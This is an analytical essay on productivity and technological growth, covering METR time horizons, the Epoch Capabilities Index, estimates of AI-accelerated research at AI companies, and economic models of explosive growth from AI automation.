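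Productivity in American construction has declined more broadly. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) reports that output per worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, a fall of about 1% a year. Output per worker in the whole economy rose substantially over the same period. Part of the fall in construction could be an error in the price indices, which may miss improvements in the quality of buildings. But the number of homes built per worker also fell or, at best, stayed flat.

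Builders today have better tools and materials than in 1970, and Americans still want houses, so lost knowledge and weak demand are unlikely to explain the fall in productivity. Edward Glaeser and colleagues blame local land-use rules, which keep projects small and so keep building firms from growing large enough to be efficient. If they are right, the failure is again institutional. Measured productivity can therefore fall while the technology improves.

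### How long a loss lasts

The harm a reversal does depends on how strongly progress builds on itself. Suppose a level that has been growing by 2% a year suddenly halves, and the equation at the start of this section still holds from the lower level.

| B | Growth rate just after the loss | Years to regain the old level |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (linear) | 4% | 25 |
| 0 (exponential) | 2% | 35 |
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate) | 1.4% | 42 |
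| 1 (Kremer's model) | 1% | 50 |

When B is above 0, the feedback that speeds up progress in good times also makes a loss harder to repair, because the growth rate falls along with the level.

Before industrialisation, recovering from a halving would have taken far longer. At 0.06% a year, roughly the growth rate of the world's population between AD 1 and 1500, a doubling takes more than 1,100 years. Societies can recover faster if they can learn from neighbours. Western Europe lost much of Greek medicine, but scholars in the Islamic world preserved it and later reintroduced it. Tasmanians had no contact with anyone who could have done the same for them.

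*Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) argues that large populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose a technique by chance. A technique is also less likely to disappear worldwide if several regions use it. Suppose five regions each have a one in ten chance of losing a technique in a given century. If the losses are independent, the chance that all five lose it in that century is 1 in 100,000. But a pandemic or a nuclear war could strike all five at once, and then the chance would be much higher.

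Books and computers also preserve instructions that once existed only in people's memories, although some skills still require practice. A large world population does little to protect such a skill if only one organisation practises it. Only NASA has ever landed people on the Moon, and it has not done so since 1972, even though the world's population has more than doubled since then.

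## Is AI progress compounding, accelerating or levelling off?

Two well-known charts of AI progress cover many of the same systems, but one shows exponential growth and the other shows linear growth. The first tracks the length of task that the best systems can complete, measured by how long it would take a person, and that length has doubled every few months. The second tracks a general ability score, which rises by about the same number of points every year.

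### How METR measures a time horizon

The first chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

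probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β (beta) measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.8, for example, a system with a two-hour horizon completes about 75% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and AI usually finishes much faster. A system with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because the test tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire, because someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

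In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of tasks. GPT-4, which the AI company OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which its rival Anthropic released in November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. The fitted growth rate depends on where the fit starts:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | × 3.6 |
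| since 2023 | 131 days | × 6.9 |
| since 2024 | 89 days | × 17 |

All three fits assume exponential growth. The doubling time gets shorter as the fits exclude the early models, so the growth rate on this scale seems to have risen, as it must for the strong version of the claim to be true.

### The same progress as a straight line

The second chart shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early systems score close to zero and later ones get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the index's method. The method estimates each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. Because some systems have taken both old and new tests, the index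 can compare systems that never took the same one.

The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Epoch found that this was nearly twice the earlier pace, so the whole record looks more like two straight lines than one.

Percentages are meaningless for these gains because the index's zero is arbitrary, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. But the gains can be converted into time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that each gain of about five points went with a doubling of METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. Fifteen points a year is therefore about three doublings, or one about every four months.

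The linear chart and the exponential chart therefore agree. For the same systems, progress has B = −1 when measured in index points and B = 0 when measured in hours. A ten-point gain quadruples a system's hours, whether from one to four or from ten to 40, but the second gain adds ten times as many hours as the first.

Someone could just as easily invent a third scale on which the same progress is hyperbolic, so whether AI progress looks explosive depends on what the chart measures. That choice should depend on what people want to know. Hours of human work are closer to economic value than index points are, but they are still an imperfect scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier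 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How much of the speed-up is real

Fithian's result suggests that part of the speed-up since 2024 comes from the measurement scale. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It doubled about every 80 days in that period, when the best systems crossed most of the easy stretch of the scale. Over the next nine months, to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 113 days, which is slower but still faster than the long-run trend.

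The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2024 it has been 109 days on METR's older set and 89 days on the newer one, for nearly the same systems. METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its estimates of recent horizons by as much as a quarter.

Errors in the human task times affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. For example, an error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not rule out that METR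 gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

The faster pace could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It links the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could expand this training much faster than their computing budgets while it used a small share of them, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budgets do.

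The next few systems showed no sign of slowing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five. Its author had expected 24 hours by the end of 2026. But METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to just over 12, so these two estimates alone don't establish how fast the horizon was growing.

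### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's next major system, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. When it added the result to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

To estimate a system's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer. Just 5 of those 31 have times from people who completed them, and METR relies on estimates for the rest. If a horizon estimate rested on these 31 tasks alone, chance would typically move the success rate by about 9 percentage points. With β at 0.8, that would change the horizon by a factor of about 1.6, as much as the trend adds in two and a half months. Once a system completes most of the long tasks as well, METR can tell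 that its horizon is long but can hardly put an upper limit on it.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a new set of tasks that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that AI remains weaker at work that requires judgment. For example, when METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

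This unevenness may come from the way developers train AI. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to use for teaching AI to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Performance on checkable tasks can therefore keep rising exponentially while the skills that improve most slowly hold back the work as a whole.

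### A levelling curve fitted to METR's data

The start of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so steady doubling so far does not rule out a limit. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a curve that levels off fits METR's data just as well as an exponential. They fitted a simple S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, and the yearly gains shrink after that.

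The S-curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes against the measured horizons, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the S-curve, as the paper acknowledges, because Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve predicts 10 minutes for a system that manages 1, the error is only 9 minutes, although the prediction is ten times too high. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems, which have the longest horizons.

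The paper does not state the curve's limit, but its steepest point, in June 2025, gives a good idea of it, because a simple S-curve is steepest halfway to its limit. The systems released just before and after that point had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the limit must be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after the last system in the data, and METR estimated its horizon on the same tasks at 289 minutes, with a margin of error wide enough to include 200. The simple S-curve failed within months, as Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 720 minutes, more than three times the implied limit, and Claude Mythos Preview reached nearly five times the limit.

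METR's original exponential trend was also too low. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 280 minutes by April 2026, less than a third of the time horizon measured for Claude Mythos Preview.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, in which the effects of two technologies multiply. These are the base model, which developers train to predict text, and reasoning, in which the system works through intermediate steps before answering. Developers have trained reasoning directly since 2024. Each technology follows its own S-curve. If both double, the horizon quadruples, so a new technology can keep the horizon growing quickly while an older one levels off. In the fit, the base model passed its steepest point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to do so in June 2026. The forecast stays close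 to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off unless another breakthrough arrives.

That prediction is harder to test because few published horizons date from after July 2026. METR's November results show continued exponential growth on checkable tasks, which counts against the prediction, but they come from a different set of tasks.

Figures that OpenAI released on its base models support half of the paper's account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes how well each model predicted text it had not seen in training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, predicted text about equally well, which fits the claim that base models had levelled off and that reasoning kept progress going. But predictions then improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, so base models did level off, at least at OpenAI, but had not reached a limit.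 The measurements come from OpenAI and use a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact.

Ge and colleagues offered their curves as a warning that forecasts are fragile, and the warning still holds even though the first curve proved wrong. METR notes that when data cover only the early part of an S-curve, tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of its limit. That is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but it also means the data cannot rule out a ceiling.

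### When AI supplies the research effort

The equation for ideas is more useful than a trend line, which cannot show whether progress will speed up once AI does the research. In the equation, technology grows at the rate θ·S^λ·A^(φ−1), where *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. So far, *S* has been a number of people, which no longer rises automatically with output. If AI systems can do the research, *S* can rise with *A* again. For example, if better software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same computers can run twice as many, so *S* doubles when *A* doubles.

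If *S* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). This is the report's equation with

B = λ − (1−φ)

Growth accelerates if B is above 0, or equivalently if λ/(1−φ) is above 1, because the extra research effort then more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If the ratio is below 1, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

The table sets λ at 0.6, so that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

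| 1−φ | λ/(1−φ) | B | Change in growth rate with each doubling of *A* | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | rises by 7% | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | none | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.15 | falls by 10% | 16.7 years |

Whether growth accelerates or slows depends on a fairly small difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find. Acceleration can be gradual, though. In the first row, the growth rate takes ten doublings to double. The curve would reach infinity after about 15 years, but physical limits would intervene before then.

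Past technologies fall on both sides of the threshold. Bloom and colleagues' published estimates correspond to a ratio of about 5 for computer chips and about 0.3 for the whole American economy. AI software could be like either, and a few years of data from a handful of companies are not yet enough to tell which.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider it plausible, based on economic growth models, that automated research could start a runaway feedback loop. They still expect progress to be roughly continuous relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort. But if those inputs grow very quickly, even continuous progress could leave people little time to react.

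### How computing power limits the loop

AI systems that do research need computers both to run on and for their experiments. New training methods have to be tested, and the largest tests use thousands of chips for weeks. If the number of AI researchers doubles but the supply of chips stays the same, each has half as much computing power for experiments.

Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally, so that effective research effort is the square root of the product of *S* and computing power, *C*. With *C* fixed, doubling *S* raises effective effort by only 41%, which in effect lowers λ from 0.6 to 0.3. In the first row of the table, B then drops from 0.1 to −0.2, so each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 13% instead of raising it by 7%.

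More chips can keep growth going. In this example, if computing power grows at a constant rate, it provides both more AI researchers and more experiments, and *A* eventually doubles three times for every doubling of *C*. That growth is fast but only exponential, and it depends on chip factories and power stations that take years to build.

The square root also assumes that clever researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If they can't (an elasticity of substitution well below 1), experiments become a bottleneck, and extra researchers eventually add almost nothing. If researchers find ways to learn as much from far smaller experiments, the limit weakens.

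### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Even if the 26% share is accurate, it need not make research much faster. If that part of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work. But AI can also help people with the work they still lead.

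Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report expressed less certainty and put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated from one of that version's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, so the difference between "not yet two" and "about two" was mostly a matter of wording.

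METR had access to that private version because Anthropic let METR staff examine internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

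The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On an index where equal steps represent equal ratios of task length, a steeper line means that task length, measured in hours, is growing at a faster rate. If the 1.9 estimate is right, progress is accelerating in the strong sense.

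The estimated acceleration depends on which models are included and how the data are analysed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. The blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. That would explain why Epoch's index of the best public models shows no similar change, but so could the index's exclusion of unreleased models.

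It is also unclear how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI but calls that number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both claims can be true, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

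In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought, and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. In an earlier review, METR (2026) also criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing.

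Under the equation, a large gain for each person can shrink to a modest one for the company. If research effort rose 12-fold and λ were 0.6, progress would be 4.4 times as fast. With computing power fixed, as in the example above, it would be only 2.1 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, but the match may be a coincidence, since the 12-fold figure is unreliable and the exponents are illustrative.

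A single doubling of the pace does not show that B is above 0. If staff start using AI assistants and research effort roughly triples, a λ of 0.6 gives a doubling even without feedback. The pace would then fall again as ideas got harder to find. The loop is self-accelerating only if improvements produced by AI itself keep raising the pace. METR was told that AI still contributes mainly by assisting people, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

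METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But it adds that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and that it is not confident in its conclusion (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI contributes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question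 whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's judgment is more independent than Anthropic's own figures, but it rests on data that Anthropic supplied.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own) succeed at its researchers' everyday work. It estimates that between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures are self-reported too. They vary widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

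Naam takes the same data as evidence that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and broken tools. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. The horizons he derives from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI estimates how long its own researchers would need. Naam says this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

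He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's figures look much better at a 50% success rate. A curve of METR's type, drawn through the two success rates for each month, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
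| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extend the curve well below the task lengths it was fitted to. Still, agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Progress over the same seven months therefore looks rapid and exponential at a 50% success rate but nearly flat at 80%. METR has found similar trends at both rates on its own tasks, so the difference here may come from the messiness of real work.

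The tasks may also have changed. METR gives every system the same tests, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The success rate understates the improvement if they give better agents harder or vaguer work, and overstates it if they learn which jobs agents do well and stop assigning the others.

Self-accelerating research depends heavily on reliability. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete a ten-step task only 11% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete it 60% of the time. Until agents can find and fix their own mistakes, people have to check the work, and better software does not increase the number of people available to do that.

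## What follows for forecasts of transformative AI

An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years and would grow by about 60% between 2026 and 2050. At 30% a year, it would double in 2.6 years and grow more than 500-fold over the same period. *Explosive growth* usually means growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, and no past growth on record comes near that rate.

The steady trend of economic growth in rich countries gives no reason to expect a transformation soon. American output per person has grown roughly 30-fold since 1820, and at 2% a year another 30-fold rise would take about 170 years.

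Over the longer record, gross world product first grew faster than 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% in 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900, according to figures Davidson takes from Roodman. Davidson notes that a naive extrapolation gives 30% growth within a few decades. But growth has already fallen behind a hyperbolic curve, on which each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before. The rise from 0.3% to 3% took about 500 years, so the next should have taken about 50 and brought growth to 30% in the 1950s.

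Restarting the projection from recent growth gives later dates. In the table, gross world product initially grows by 3.7% a year, its average between 2000 and 2019, and then follows the report's equation.

| B | Years until growth reaches 30% a year |
|---|---|
| 1 (Kremer's model) | 24 |
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate) | 43 |
| 0.1 | 236 |
| 0 or below | never |

Since 1960 the growth rate has fallen as the world economy has grown (last row). Anyone forecasting explosive growth this century therefore needs a reason to expect B to become positive again.

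### Davidson's argument

Davidson wanted to check a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who gave AI about a 50% chance of raising world growth to 20 or 30% a year by 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100. Those numbers would have to be wrong if economics gave strong grounds to expect growth of 3% a year until 2100. He concluded that economics does not give strong grounds to expect this.

His main argument is that AI could restore the feedback loop that broke when richer families began having fewer children. More ideas would raise output, higher output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. He adds that many models built to explain the steady growth of the past century also predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers almost completely. His third argument, which doesn't depend on a model, is that growth has sped up greatly before for reasons economists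 still dispute, so 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another acceleration. That is a fair reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't help predict when an acceleration would come.

Davidson found that economists disagreed with him. In the most thorough survey he could find, the experts expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and every one of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. However, the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates, did not mention advanced AI and had no questions about unlikely outcomes. The respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

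He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth declines. He therefore thinks growth this century could be anywhere from almost zero to explosive, depending mainly on whether AI can do the work of people.

### Workers that a company can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how well AI would have to substitute for human labor to cause explosive growth. They start from the premise that an economy can accumulate machines and ideas by investing, but higher output no longer produces more people.

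Suppose an economy doubles its machines and its research effort. In the equation for ideas, doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^r, where r is the ratio λ/(1−φ). Doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^β, where β (beta) measures how strongly output depends on them. If the two effects together more than double output, each round of investment pays for a larger one, and growth accelerates. The condition is

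r + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy. If workers receive 70% of income, β is about 0.3. Doubling both machines and research then raises output only 1.5-fold, so the feedback loop fades. But if AI and robots can do everything workers do, a company can buy more labour just as it buys more machines, and β rises towards 1. At β = 1, the same doubling raises output 2.5-fold. Growth would become hyperbolic even at β = 0.7.

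This threshold is much easier to pass than the one for AI software on a fixed stock of chips, where r alone must exceed 1, because a growing economy can also build more chips, robots and factories. The threshold already allows for ideas getting harder to find, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises as an objection. A low r makes acceleration slower but doesn't prevent it if machines can replace labour.

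Even without new ideas, growth in the number of AI workers might raise output by more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, and that hardware able to match it costs about $15,000. At that price, a country could reach this growth rate by investing at least 20% of its output, as many countries already do. But if an AI worker needed ten times as much hardware, the country would have to invest its entire output to grow that fast. The calculation also assumes that the equipment loses much less than 30% of its value each year, which is doubtful for computer chips.

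Their remaining argument is that if companies automated a large share of work within a few years, output could jump even if growth later slowed.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and customers who prefer goods made by people. They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only if governments coordinated worldwide for a long time, even as the cost of training AI fell. They dismiss many of the other objections as too vague, because critics rarely calculate how much growth a bottleneck would still allow. That complaint is reasonable, but a bottleneck nobody has measured can still limit growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against placing much confidence in that estimate because they apply their models far outside the conditions in which economists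 have tested them.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 at ten times the speed. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not think or hold elections ten times faster, so for decision-making, it would be as if everyone in a normal century were awake for less than two hours a day.

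"A century of progress" could mean several different amounts. If the level of technology has been growing by 2% a year and stands at 1 today, the phrase has at least these readings:

| What the next ten years add | Level after ten years | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| as much as the past 100 years added | 1.86 | 6.4% |
| 100 times this year's increment | 3 | 11.6% |
| as much as 100 more years of 2% growth would add | 7.24 | 21.9% |

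The first reading matches the replay of the past century, and the third matches the thought experiment that follows it, in which all the technology expected by 2125 arrives within ten years. The third requires more than three times the growth rate of the first, although both describe a century of progress in a decade. None of the readings implies growth as high as 30% a year. Ten years at that rate would equal about 130 years of growth at 2%.

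The argument depends on how fast research effort could grow. Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI systems grows about 4.5-fold a year, that better training methods contribute a further factor of three, and that improvements made after training contribute another factor of three. They expect this growth to raise total research effort far above its previous trend once AI does as much thinking as all human researchers.

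The equation for ideas shows how much research effort that would take. Suppose technology normally grows by 1% a year, λ is 1, and φ is −2, which is roughly what Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply for the whole American economy. Raising growth to 10% a year would first require ten times as much research effort. Keeping it there over the decade would require a further twentyfold increase, because each advance makes the next one harder. By the end, effort would have to be about 200 times today's level. That would be a very large increase for human researchers, but at the rates MacAskill and Moorhouse give for AI, it would take less than two years.

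The main doubt about this forecast is whether more thinking can replace the rest of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect much less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and high-energy physics, than in mathematics or computer science. If most valuable inventions depend on experiments, a 200-fold rise in thinking could bring far less than a century of progress.

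### Reasons to expect slower change

Vinding uses existing trends to argue against a growth explosion. Economists' long-range projections mostly show growth slowing. Moore's law is running into physical limits, and the combined performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers is below what the 1993–2013 trend predicted for the fastest one alone. He doubts that better software can make up for slower hardware progress, because software has mostly improved along with hardware.

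One of his replies has held up poorly. He answered the objection that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had grown exponentially by saying that the growth seemed to have stopped after 2018 and was too expensive to last. But MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that this computing power grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2010 into the 2020s. Companies made up for slower improvement in chips for a time by buying many more of them. His broader case may still hold, since spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, but higher spending can postpone a technical limit for years.

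In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that rapid progress in the laboratory is weak evidence of how fast the economy will change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own speed. A hospital, for example, cannot put a new system in charge of patients as soon as it does well on a test, because someone must first check it in practice, change how staff work and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

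Narayanan and Kapoor could be right even if AI research accelerates. If AI's abilities double every four months, that has little immediate effect on an organisation that takes five years to change its procedures. Their argument is weaker where AI companies can use their own products without waiting for anyone else, as they do in software and AI research. It is also weaker for new companies built around AI, which have no old procedures to change.

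Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about history, and that technical knowledge cannot settle the disagreement. The two groups differ over whether machines can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what shape technological progress takes in the long run.

Fisher and Severini trace the belief in ever faster progress from Adams through the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge to Kurzweil. In 1983 Vinge said he was more certain that a technological "singularity" would come than of how it would happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued more cautiously that a radical transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible. Fisher and Severini think that even such cautious versions tend to assume that history has a direction.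 They also warn that the belief can help make itself true, because anyone convinced that powerful AI is coming has a reason to build it first.

Their history explains why experts with the same technical knowledge reach opposite conclusions, but not which conclusion is right. The criticism fits Kurzweil better than it fits Erdil and Besiroglu, whose forecast would be wrong if a few measurable numbers turned out differently.

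### Jones and the weak links

Charles Jones makes the most detailed economic case for slow change, though he accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he says AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to have only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

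In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the economy as a long list of tasks, all of them essential. Either people or machines can do each task, and companies switch to machines when machines become cheaper. In every American industry they studied, machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth therefore comes mostly from moving tasks to machines. If American companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

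The tasks that people still do are the bottlenecks, or "weak links". Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.3 and calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks perfectly and in unlimited amounts. If those tasks account for a share *s* of spending, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula assumes that the people and machines freed by AI add nothing to the remaining tasks. If all of them could move to those tasks and do them equally well, output would be larger by a further factor of 1/(1−s). The table shows both cases.

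| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| software (2% of spending) | × 1.01 | × 1.03 | × 1.02 | × 1.04 |
| half of all paid work (33%) | × 1.19 | × 1.78 | × 1.5 | × 2.25 |
| nearly everything (95%) | × 3.6 | × 72 | × 20 | × 400 |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row to represent all the work a person could do remotely on a computer. If σ is 0.3 and the gain is spread over ten years, automating this work would add 2 to 6 percentage points to yearly growth. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but still far below 30%. In the third row, growth over the same ten years would be 14% to 53% a year. A burst of explosive growth is therefore still possible with weak links, but it depends on automating nearly all work, including physical work, within a short time.

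Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on a fuller model in which workers can move between tasks and automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

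Their measure of feedback corresponds to 1 + B in the report's equation, so B is about −0.05 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second. In this model, B determines whether growth eventually explodes. Even with B at about 1.06, the explosion takes about 40 years, because the weak links have to disappear first.

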